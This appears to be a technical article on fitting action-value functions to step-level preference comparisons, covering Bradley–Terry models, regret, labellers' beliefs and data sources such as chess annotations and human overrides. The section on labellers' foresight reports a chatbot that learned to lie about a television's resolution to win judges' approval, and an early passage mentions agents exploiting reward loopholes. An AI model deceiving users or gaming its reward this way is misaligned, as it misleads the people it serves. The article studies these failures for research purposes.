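# Learning Action-Value Functions from Step-Level Preferences

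## Returns, action values and the three sizes of comparison

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot controller, a game player or a language model, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent receives a numerical reward after each decision and learns to maximize the total. Many of these methods estimate an action-value function, or Q-function, which gives the total reward to expect after taking a particular action in a particular situation. An agent with an accurate Q-function can act well by always picking the action with the highest value.

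For many tasks, however, nobody knows how to write the reward function. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give household robots and cars in busy city traffic as examples. They also describe agents that scored well without doing the task by exploiting loopholes in badly specified rewards. People who cannot score driving numerically can often still tell which of two manoeuvres is better. Most methods that use such judgements first convert them into a reward function and then train the agent on it. A more direct approach fits the Q-function to step-level comparisons, which are judgements of the form "in this state, action a is better than action b".

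### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, a description of its situation complete enough that earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next, and it chooses an action a. The agent then receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′, which may be random. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability that it picks a in s. Running a policy until the task ends produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions.

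The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task can go on forever, if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The designer chooses both γ and the reward function, and the choice of γ can change which action is best.

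### Action values and the Bellman equation

The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows π. The first action need not be one that π would ever choose, which makes the function useful for comparing alternatives. Averaging Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π takes in s gives V^π(s).

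The difference between the two is the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The policy should take actions with a positive advantage more often. The advantages average to zero when actions are drawn from the policy itself.

The return from now on equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

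Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]

The expectation runs over the possible next states s′, and states where the task has ended have value zero. The equation replaces a long sum of future rewards with a relation between neighbouring steps, and much of reinforcement learning consists of ways to solve it. Classical dynamic programming solves it with known rewards and transition probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning uses sampled transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*).

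An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. Its action-value function is Q*, and it satisfies a version of the same equation in which the agent always makes the best next choice:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

Q* is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, while Q^π is its value if the agent continues to follow π, mistakes included. Picking the action with the highest Q* in every state is an optimal policy.

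### A task with two decisions

A task with two states, s0 and s1, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9 illustrates how these quantities behave. The agent starts in s0, where the action "take" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while "wait" gives no reward and leads to s1. In s1, the action "good" gives a reward of 2 and "bad" gives 0, and both end the task.

The calculation of Q* works backwards from s1. Nothing follows either action there, so their values are their rewards, 2 and 0, and the highest return from s1 is 2. Waiting in s0 gives a reward of 0 immediately and 2 one step later, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The value of taking is its reward, 1.

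| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Q* | Advantage under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | take | 1 | end | 1 | −0.8 |
| s0 | wait | 0 | s1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| s1 | good | 2 | end | 2 | 0 |
| s1 | bad | 0 | end | 0 | −2 |

The optimal policy waits and then chooses "good", even though "take" has the higher immediate reward. Which action is better in s0 depends on γ and on what the agent does later. At γ = 0.5 the two actions tie at 1, and below that "take" is better. If a policy π chooses each action in s1 with equal probability, V^π(s1) is 1 and Q^π(s0, wait) is only 0.9, so "take" is better for an agent that then follows π.

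### The Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons are not numbers, so learning from them requires some assumption about how preferences relate to underlying scores. Nearly all of this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams. Each option i has a score u_i, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j depends only on the difference in scores:

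P(i ≻ j) = σ(β(u_i − u_j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbol ≻ means "preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The multiplier β, the choice consistency, sets how reliably the judge picks the higher-scoring option. Many papers omit β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

In s0, Q* is 0.8 higher for "wait" than for "take". If an annotator's preferences follow Q*, the annotator prefers "wait" about 69% of the time with β = 1 and about 98% of the time with β = 5. Real labels may track something other than Q*.

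In practice, only the labels are known, so a learning algorithm searches for the scores that make them most probable. Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities.

### The usual method: a reward model first

Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Early methods used comparisons to choose directly between policies. The method that became standard instead has two stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents its best-known version and applies it to Atari games and simulated robots.

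Their annotators watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each clip showed a segment, which is a short stretch of a trajectory. The system stored each comparison as a triple (ξ₁, ξ₂, μ), where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the segments and μ puts all its weight on the one the annotator preferred, or half on each for a tie. It did not store pairs that the annotators could not compare.

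The first stage trains a neural network r̂(s, a), the reward model, to predict these verdicts. The score of a segment is the sum of its predicted rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two such sums into a probability:

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = σ(Σ r̂ over ξ₁ − Σ r̂ over ξ₂)

Training adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the segment that the annotator chose. Under the plain formula, the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap in reward between two segments grows. But people make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

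In the second stage, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy, using r̂ in place of the missing reward. The two stages can alternate or, as in the 2017 experiments, run at the same time. As the policy improves, it supplies new clips, annotators compare some of them, and these comparisons are used to update the reward model. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Annotators gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

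Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, list the papers that scaled this recipe up to large language models between 2019 and 2022, and *UBP2* (2026) still fits its reward model to segment comparisons with the same summed-reward formula. Papers differ on whether they discount rewards. Christiano and colleagues did not discount them inside a clip, which treats the annotator as indifferent to when things happen within those one or two seconds. Khorasani and colleagues do discount when describing the same pipeline for whole trajectories. According to *SP3O* (2026), most existing work assumes that labels follow the undiscounted sum of rewards within the segment.

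### Three sizes of comparison

Comparisons differ in how much behaviour the annotator judges at once. The largest unit is the whole trajectory, from the first state to the last. The middle one is the segment. The smallest is a single action, which the annotator compares with another action available in the same state. Each produces a different kind of record:

| What the annotator compares | Record | An instance from the two-decision task |
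|---|---|---|
| Two whole trajectories | (τ+, τ−) | "wait, then good" over "take" |
| Two segments | (ξ₁, ξ₂, μ) | "good" in s1 over "take" in s0 |
| Two actions in one state | (s, a+, a−) | in s0, "wait" over "take" |

The plus sign marks the option that the annotator preferred. A trajectory-level record contains every state and action in both runs but only one preference label, so it does not show which actions led to the preference. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes linking the preference to the states and actions that mattered as a general challenge for such data, and this may mean that more labels are needed. A step-level record contains the state and the two actions, but nothing about what happened next.

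The smallest unit has no settled name. Abdelkareem and colleagues use the term "action preferences", and Khorasani and colleagues use "state-wise feedback". Some older work also compares two states, with no action involved.

A step-level comparison differs from a comparison of two segments of length one in two ways, although each option in both is a single state-action pair. First, a step-level comparison holds the state fixed, while two segments can start from different states, as the clips generally did in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Second, the options are usually scored differently. A segment of length one is scored by its immediate reward, so "take" beats "wait" by 1 to 0. If the actions are scored by Q* instead, "wait" wins by 1.8 to 1.

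Some applications routinely produce step-level records. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) use the example of a recommendation page that shows a user two items and observes which one the user clicks. The state is the user's current context, and the pair shown can influence what the user looks at next. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo note that step-level and trajectory-level feedback are not directly reducible to each other.

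For language models, the size of a comparison depends on what counts as an action. A typical record contains a prompt and two complete responses, one of which an annotator preferred. If a whole response is one action, this is a step-level comparison with the prompt as the shared state. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, the same record compares two trajectories that share a starting point.

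### What the step-level route skips

With step-level records, the Bradley–Terry formula can take action values as its scores:

P(a+ ≻ a− | s) = σ(β[Q(s, a+) − Q(s, a−)])

A learning algorithm then adjusts Q until these probabilities match the labels, and the agent picks the action with the highest fitted value. Earlier methods also interpreted human feedback as information about action values. Kaufmann and colleagues point to TAMER, a 2009 method that treats an evaluator's feedback as samples of Q*, and to the later COACH, which treats it as samples of the advantage. Both learn from evaluations of one behaviour at a time, whereas the step-level approach needs only a choice between two actions.

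This route has no reward model, and it doesn't have to carry later rewards back to earlier decisions because an action value already includes them. In the two-decision task, the two-stage method has to learn that "good" gives a reward of 2 and then use the Bellman equation to find that "wait" has a value of 1.8. If labels follow Q*, comparisons in s0 show that "wait" is better than "take" without any data from s1, and if β is known, the share of labels favoring each action gives the difference in value, 0.8. The same labels would fit values of 0.8 and 0 as well as the true values of 1.8 and 1, so recovering the discounted returns themselves requires information beyond the comparisons.

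## What a preference between two actions measures

A step-level comparison does not record why someone preferred one action to the other. An annotator who prefers "take" to "wait" in s0 may care only about the next reward, or may expect the agent to waste its chance in s1. The Bradley–Terry formula is the same whatever the scores represent, so whoever fits the model has to decide what the scores mean.

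There are four main candidates: the immediate reward, Q^π for the agent's current policy, Q* and the action value under the labeller's own policy. The last of these is the return that the labeller would expect after taking over from the agent. In the two-decision task, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the same question gets four different answers:

| Score behind the label | Behaviour in s1 | Score of "wait" | Score of "take" | Probability of preferring "wait" |
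|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | ignored | 0 | 1 | σ(−1) = 0.27 |
| Q^π for the current policy | "good" half the time | 0.9 | 1 | σ(−0.1) = 0.48 |
| Q for the labeller's policy | "good" 80% of the time | 1.44 | 1 | σ(0.44) = 0.61 |
| Q* | always "good" | 1.8 | 1 | σ(0.8) = 0.69 |

How to use the fitted function depends on which row is true. If labels follow immediate rewards, it is a reward function, and the agent still has to plan with it. If they follow Q*, choosing the action with the highest score is optimal. If they follow Q^π, choosing that action improves on π but may not give the best policy. In this example, the agent would choose "take" in s0 and "good" in s1, for a return of 1 instead of 1.8. Once the agent has learned to choose "good", new labels under its new policy would favour "wait", making the old labels out of date. Scores that follow the labeller's policy identify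 the best first action only if the agent then acts as the labeller would.

The labels alone are seldom enough to determine which row applies. If 61% of annotators prefer "wait", they may be following their own policy with β = 1, or following Q* less consistently, with β = 0.55. If the rewards are unknown, the annotators may also be comparing immediate rewards, with the reward for waiting 0.44 higher than the reward for taking. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about segments. Its general preference model contains an unspecified function g, which is fitted to the data with the usual cross-entropy loss. Whether g is a reward function or an optimal advantage function depends on how people produced the labels.

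Misreading what a preference measures can produce a bad policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study people who compare two transitions from the same state and take future rewards into account. If a designer assumes these choices reflect immediate reward, and has enough data linking all the states, the fitted "reward" equals the value function plus a constant. In their three-state example, the agent spends a long time in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, then reaches a goal with a large reward and starts again. The intermediate state has a high value because it leads to the goal, so an agent trained on value as if it were reward stays there forever and earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Some similar mistakes are less harmful. The 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues proves that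 using an exact optimal advantage function as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

### How the continuation and the discount factor reverse a preference

If the agent will choose "good" in s1 with probability p, waiting is worth 2γp and taking is worth 1, so "wait" is better only when 2γp exceeds 1. At γ = 0.9, the two actions tie at p ≈ 0.56. Two annotators who agree about every reward can therefore disagree about which action is better in s0 because one expects the agent to choose "good" 50% of the time and the other expects 60%.

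The discount factor can reverse the preference too. At γ = 0.4, waiting is worth only 0.8 under Q*, and the probability of preferring it falls from 0.69 to σ(−0.2) = 0.45. Under the immediate-reward reading, the probability stays at 0.27 for every γ. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that if labels on segments of length one reflect only immediate reward, no number of them can reveal the discount factor, even though it helps determine the optimal policy.

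Labels that reflect action values depend on the annotator's discount factor, which nobody observes. Knox and colleagues add that, according to research in psychology and economics, people do not typically use the exponential discounting that the factor γ represents. An annotator's long-run judgement may therefore differ from the designer's Q* even when the annotator and designer have the same rewards and future behaviour in mind.

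Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the argument about continuations to chains of reasoning. Citing earlier psychological research on mental simulation, they argue that someone judging an unfinished solution imagines how it will continue. In their hypothetical example, one partial path lies on the optimal route and another leads to a poor outcome. The reward so far and the path itself don't determine which one an evaluator prefers. An evaluator who expects a good continuation prefers the optimal route, while one who expects a bad continuation may prefer the other.

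### Why regret over one step compares optimal advantages

The main rival to the summed-reward model of segment preferences uses regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of optimal. The 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues defines the regret of one transition as

regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a) = −A*(s, a)

where V* and A* are the state value and advantage under an optimal policy. An optimal action has zero regret and any other action has positive regret. The regret of a longer segment is the sum over its steps. The probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁), so for two segments of length one it is

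σ(A*(s₁, a₁) − A*(s₂, a₂))

If both actions are taken in the same state, V*(s) cancels in the difference between their advantages, leaving Q*(s, a₁) − Q*(s, a₂). For step-level comparisons, the regret model is therefore the same as one that compares the actions' Q* values.

The regret and Q* models can give different preference probabilities when the two actions are taken in different states. For example, "good" in s1 and "wait" in s0 are both optimal, so the regret model gives each a probability of 0.5. Their Q* values are 2 and 1.8, which gives "good" a probability of 0.55, and their immediate rewards are 2 and 0, which gives it 0.88. An annotator who compares clips from different states has to decide whether to favor good decisions or fortunate situations, but doesn't face that choice when the clips share a state.

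Preferences based on regret can also differ from those based on observed reward when outcomes are random. Knox and colleagues consider a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so the regret model predicts a preference for it whichever way the gamble turned out. Someone who judges by the observed reward prefers the safe action after a loss and the risky one after a win. The preference of an annotator who saw the outcome may therefore reflect luck as well as the quality of the decision.

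Some recent work replaces optimal future behaviour with the behaviour that produced the data. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Kim et al., 2025) uses the term "likelihood mismatch" for the error that arises when a learner treats all its data as the work of an optimal policy, and so attributes differences in outcome to chance when they came from differences in skill. The paper defines regret as V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the policy that generated the behaviour, and its values include a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. When two actions are compared in the same state and μ is followed after either one, V* again cancels, leaving the difference in Q^μ. Under this model, a step label therefore compares Q^π values, although the other model called "regret" compares Q* values.

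### Whether people's labels follow reward or regret

Knox and colleagues tested the summed-reward and regret models on people in their 2022 study. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination paid 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Either event ended the episode. Each move cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while a coin added 1 dollar and a roadblock subtracted 1. After practising, each participant saw between 40 and 50 pairs of short paths on a ten-by-ten map and chose the left one, the right one, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers designed the map so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best move was often hard to work out.

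Of 143 participants, the researchers removed 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who had at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted held-out answers, using the true rewards and fitting only a scaling factor:

| Model | Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
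| Guessing at random | 0.69 |
| Sum of rewards in the segment | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted participants' answers better than summed reward did, but neither model predicted them well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the recorded answer a probability of roughly 57% in a typical case, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. A separate test gives clearer evidence that people look ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, participants tended to prefer the path that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

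The choice of model also affected learning. With training sets of about 90 preferences or fewer, reward functions fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under summed reward. With about 180 or more, reward functions fitted under either model always did.

The study provides limited evidence about step-level labels for two reasons. Participants in the main round of data collection saw paths of three moves rather than single actions. The researchers also compared summed reward with regret under optimal play, so the results do not show whether participants imagined an optimal driver, themselves or the van they had been watching.

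### Labellers' beliefs about what the agent will do next

Evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour is older than the regret model. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. After every step, the trainer moved a slider from −50 (a scolding and a mild shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog behaved badly, passably or well for two episodes. In the third, it always took the passable route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary.

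All trainers saw the same first step in that third episode, but their feedback averaged +9.8 if their dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good. The researchers based COACH on this finding because the advantage A^π changes in the same way. A mediocre action has a positive advantage while the agent usually does something worse, and a negative one after the agent has learned something better. A follow-up, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), proves that a version of COACH converges when feedback equals A^π.

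Comparing two actions in the same state removes part of the dependence on the agent's policy, because V^π(s) cancels. If only the agent's policy in that state changes, a mediocre action may go from being praised to being punished, while its ranking against a worse action stays the same. The agent's behaviour in later states still matters, because Q^π depends on it.

A labeller may also have mistaken beliefs about those later states. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose scoring a segment by its rewards plus the labeller's estimate of the value of what follows. For one step this is r(s, a) + V(s′), where V need not be accurate. In their example, a robot on a grid is looking for treasure. A labeller who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around prefers a move away from the treasure, expecting the robot to reappear on the other side. An algorithm that assumes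 the labeller's beliefs are correct would infer that something valuable lies in the wrong direction.

Marklund and Van Roy show that their model can separate a person's goals from such beliefs when it is given preferences over trajectories of varying length. Single-step comparisons alone cannot do this, because they depend only on the sum r(s, a) + V(s′), which stays the same when any amount is moved from V to r.

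A labeller who understands the environment perfectly may still misjudge the agent. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace A* in the regret model with the advantage under the policy that the labeller expects the agent to have after training. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so a labeller who overrates the car may prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive off the edge.

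They also bound the loss in expected return for comparisons of single transitions. If the labels contain no noise and the trained agent follows all of them, an error of δ in the labeller's action value for one state and action reduces the agent's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ). In the two-decision task, a labeller who expects perfect play from an agent that can only act at random in s1 overvalues "wait" by 0.9. The bound is then 9, but the agent loses only 0.1, because it chooses "wait", which is worth 0.9, over an action worth 1.

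In simulations on a small grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the simulated labeller assumed it would. When the agent never acted at random, labels that assumed the correct rate gave an average return of 7.92, and labels that assumed random actions half the time gave 3.47. When the agent acted at random half the time, labels that assumed the correct rate gave −7.36, and labels that assumed no random actions gave −8.45. But when the agent acted at random 10% of the time, labels that assumed the correct rate did worse, with a return of 1.47 compared with 3.11 for labels that assumed no random actions.

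Their human study used videos of a simulated self-driving car. Before labelling, one group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 per group after attention checks and balancing. People who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and the instructions encouraged people to think about the car's abilities. The study is therefore good evidence that beliefs about an agent can change labels, but weaker evidence of how much they do in ordinary labelling.

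### Whether people can judge consequences from one step

Treating labels as action values is demanding for labellers, who must predict consequences they have not observed. Knox and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that the regret model requires people to recognise optimal behaviour, which is less realistic when they lack expertise. Marklund and Van Roy add that people often want AI systems for decisions they cannot make well themselves.

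Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show how poor foresight can corrupt training. They trained a chatbot to advise shoppers, using a larger language model in place of human customers and judges. The judge compared two conversations before learning whether the purchase met the customer's needs. During training, satisfaction rose while the real usefulness of the advice fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. When the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before comparing the conversations, satisfaction and usefulness both rose. A study with human users also favoured the chatbot trained this way.

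This failure can occur only when an action can distort the labeller's forecast, as a sales pitch does. A chess move or a turn of a steering wheel is less able to do so. The experiment also used labels for whole conversations, so it is stronger evidence against relying on labellers' foresight than against step-level comparisons.

The usual reply is that experts routinely judge single steps. A chess coach can call a move a mistake long before the game ends, and a driving instructor can spot an error before it causes a collision. MacGlashan and colleagues point to professional animal trainers, who use simple signals of approval and disapproval to teach animals to guide blind people or find explosives. Ordinary people show some foresight too, as participants in the delivery study did on a map designed to be hard. However, none of these experiments had experts compare single actions, so they support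 the reply only indirectly.

Comparing two actions at a step is easier than estimating a return. In s0, the annotator only has to judge whether the agent's chance of choosing "good" is above or below 56%. If one action is better under every plausible continuation, even a rough forecast gives the right label. An accurate forecast matters most when the ranking depends on what happens later, and in those cases an annotator may be confident because of a mistaken belief about the agent.

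### Teaching labellers what to compare

A designer can ask people to use a particular score instead of guessing which one they use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the delivery task. One intervention displayed the summed reward or the regret of each path. Another taught people to calculate one of these scores before they began labelling. The mildest changed only the question, from the control group's "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

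| Intervention | Target score | People (intervention / control) | Shift towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | summed reward | 39 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Display the score | regret | 43 / 42 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Train in the same task | summed reward | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Train in the same task | regret | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 |
| Train, then label a new task | summed reward | 10 / 10 | yes, p < 0.01 |
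| Train, then label a new task | regret | 10 / 10 | none |
| Change the question | summed reward | 9 / 9 | small, p < 0.05 |
| Change the question | regret | 9 / 9 | small, not significant |

Showing people the score works, but computing it requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal. Training is more practical, so it matters that training on regret did not carry over to a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate than a sum and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people in the new task already followed regret more closely than people trained on summed reward followed summed reward. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, but they did not test this.

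Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up. The answers moved significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision, but not significantly towards the score the question was meant to encourage.

All these experiments used multi-step paths, and the regret condition always measured regret relative to optimal play. A designer who wants Q^π needs labellers to picture the agent's actual future behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limitations and showing them recordings of the current policy, updated as training proceeds. The recordings should be a representative sample, since hiding failures would bias the labels. With a simulator, the designer can instead run a chosen policy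 onward from each action and compare the results.

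## Where comparisons of single actions come from

People supply step-level comparisons when they annotate decisions or take over from an agent. Computers can supply them by simulating what follows each action, or by applying a model that already scores actions. The source determines which continuation policy the labels reflect, and therefore which action-value function a model can learn from them.

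### Annotated chess moves

Published chess games often carry comments by a strong player, who can take as long as necessary and consult books, colleagues or computers. The annotator marks notable moves with one of six symbols, from ?? for a very poor move to !! for a very good one, and often adds alternative moves. Two differently marked moves in the same position form a step-level comparison. *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, by Wirth and Fürnkranz, gives an example in which the annotator marks a pawn advance as speculative (?!) and a knight capture as very poor (??), so the advance is preferred even though it is doubtful.

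Chess annotators use one set of symbols for moves and another for positions, which range from decisively better for White to decisively better for Black. The only move that avoids immediate defeat may deserve !! even if it leaves a bad position. A move symbol therefore works like an advantage in reinforcement learning, and a position symbol works like a state value.

The implied continuation is strong play by both sides, as far as the annotator can work it out. Annotators often write it down as a line of moves. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, compared applying a label to the position just after the marked move with applying it to the position at the end of the annotator's line. Using the end of the line worked better in every case.

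The two studies drew on a commercial database of more than five million games, of which 86,767 were annotated. The annotated games yielded about 190,000 usable move comparisons, fewer than 0.2% of which directly contradicted each other. Wirth and Fürnkranz used the comparisons to set the weights of a chess engine's evaluation function, a sum of 16 features such as material and king safety. The engine generally played better when trained on more comparisons, but it remained much weaker than its original hand-tuned version, which was rated 2966 on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with 2332 for random weights.

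In the 2014 study, move comparisons alone produced much weaker engines than position comparisons, and adding them to the position comparisons did not help. The amount of data may explain part of this, since there were 5.05 million position comparisons. Both types of data also included too few lopsided positions, because annotators comment on interesting positions and rarely point out that being a queen down is bad. This may explain why the learned functions undervalued material. Adding positions in which one side had an overwhelming advantage improved the results, which supports this explanation.

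### Decisions in social simulations

*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) collected comparisons while its agents were making decisions. The agents are characters that a language model controls in a simulated town. In each of 30 social events, four to eight characters have different goals and know different parts of the plan, so they must talk to each other for the event to succeed.

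An annotator steers two or three of the characters. Whenever one of them must make a decision, OpenAI's GPT-4o generates three candidates. The annotator sees these in random order, along with the character's goal, observations and retrieved memories as context, and either picks one or writes a better one. The context is the state in the record, the accepted output is a+, and each rejected candidate is an a−.

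Eight software engineers produced 57,239 pairs in four weeks. About 34% of the pairs concern actions in the town and 18% concern dialogue. The largest group, nearly 40%, compares scores for how important a memory is. These scores are decisions inside the agent, and they affect the town only through what the character later remembers.

Gao and colleagues asked annotators to judge competence instead of taste. A good decision had to be feasible, fit what the character knew, suit the time and place, and advance the character's goal. To judge whether a decision advances a goal, an annotator has to forecast what the character will do next. The annotator also steers those later decisions, so the most natural forecast assumes the annotator's own choices. A model trained on the labels has to continue without that help.

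The researchers trained three open-weight language models, first to imitate the accepted outputs and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of an accepted output relative to a rejected one. They tested the models on ten new events, with two other language models grading the behaviour on a five-point scale. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the general pattern:

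| Version | Right place | Right time | Role | Event requirements | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.13 |
| Imitation | 2.37 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 2.93 | 2.64 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 2.75 | 2.56 | 3.08 | 2.91 | 2.71 |
| Characters steered by annotators | 3.12 | 3.07 | 3.25 | 3.41 | 3.09 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, which does not use the rejected outputs. Averaged over the three models, DPO raised the score for being in the right place by 0.21, raised no other score by more than 0.08, and slightly lowered the score for timing. The study is therefore stronger evidence for training on people's step-level choices than for contrasting those choices with the alternatives.

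### Human corrections

A person who supervises an agent can produce comparisons without answering any questions. If the agent proposes action a⁻ in state s and the person overrides it with a⁺, a learner can record the comparison (s, a⁺, a⁻).

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, applied this idea to simulated driving and robot arms. In the driving task, the screen shows where the car will go if it repeats its proposed action for the next ten steps (one second). A driver who expects a crash takes over for those ten steps. The method assumes that the driver would prefer the same correction in each of the first L predicted states, and stores one comparison for each state.

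A larger L covers more of the dangerous states the agent was heading for, but the same steering correction is less likely to be right further down the road. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap in expected return between the human and the agent is at most of order

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε is the training error, δ_pref measures how far the copied comparisons differ from the correct ones, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the data differ from those the agent visits. Increasing L lowers δ_dist and raises δ_pref. In the driving experiments, L = 4 worked best.

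With a human supervisor, the agent reached its destination in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The best competing method reached 46% with 4,900 human steps. In further tests, a trained neural network took the supervisor's place:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations and comparisons | 81% |
| The same, with random actions in place of a⁺ | 45% |
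| The same, with random actions in place of a⁻ | 38% |
| Demonstrations only | 42% |
| Comparisons only | 4% |

Here the comparisons nearly doubled the success rate, but they were almost useless without demonstrations of what to do.

The continuation behind an override is harder to identify than it appears from the record, because the person compares taking over and staying in control for a while with letting the agent carry on. The two actions therefore have different continuations. In the two-decision task, a supervisor who plans to choose "good" in s1 is right to override "take" with "wait", but the recorded preference is wrong for an agent that chooses at random in s1. Cai and colleagues' theorem uses the action-value function of the human policy, which suits an agent that also learns to imitate the human's later behaviour.

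*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses overrides to correct a critic, the part of a learning system that estimates action values. The robot receives a reward only when it completes the task. If it makes mistakes and a human rescues the attempt, ordinary training also credits those mistakes for the success. An override implies that Q(s, a⁺) should be higher than Q(s, a⁻). If the critic ranks them the other way round, the method lowers the training targets for the suspect steps before the override by up to the size of the gap. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, the average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for a leading method without the correction. The new method also trains the policy directly on the human's actions, so the corrected critic may not account for the whole gain.

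The timing of an override also provides information. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) describes labeling the robot's actions in the last K steps before an override as undesirable. These labels identify bad actions but don't give a better alternative, so they are not comparisons.

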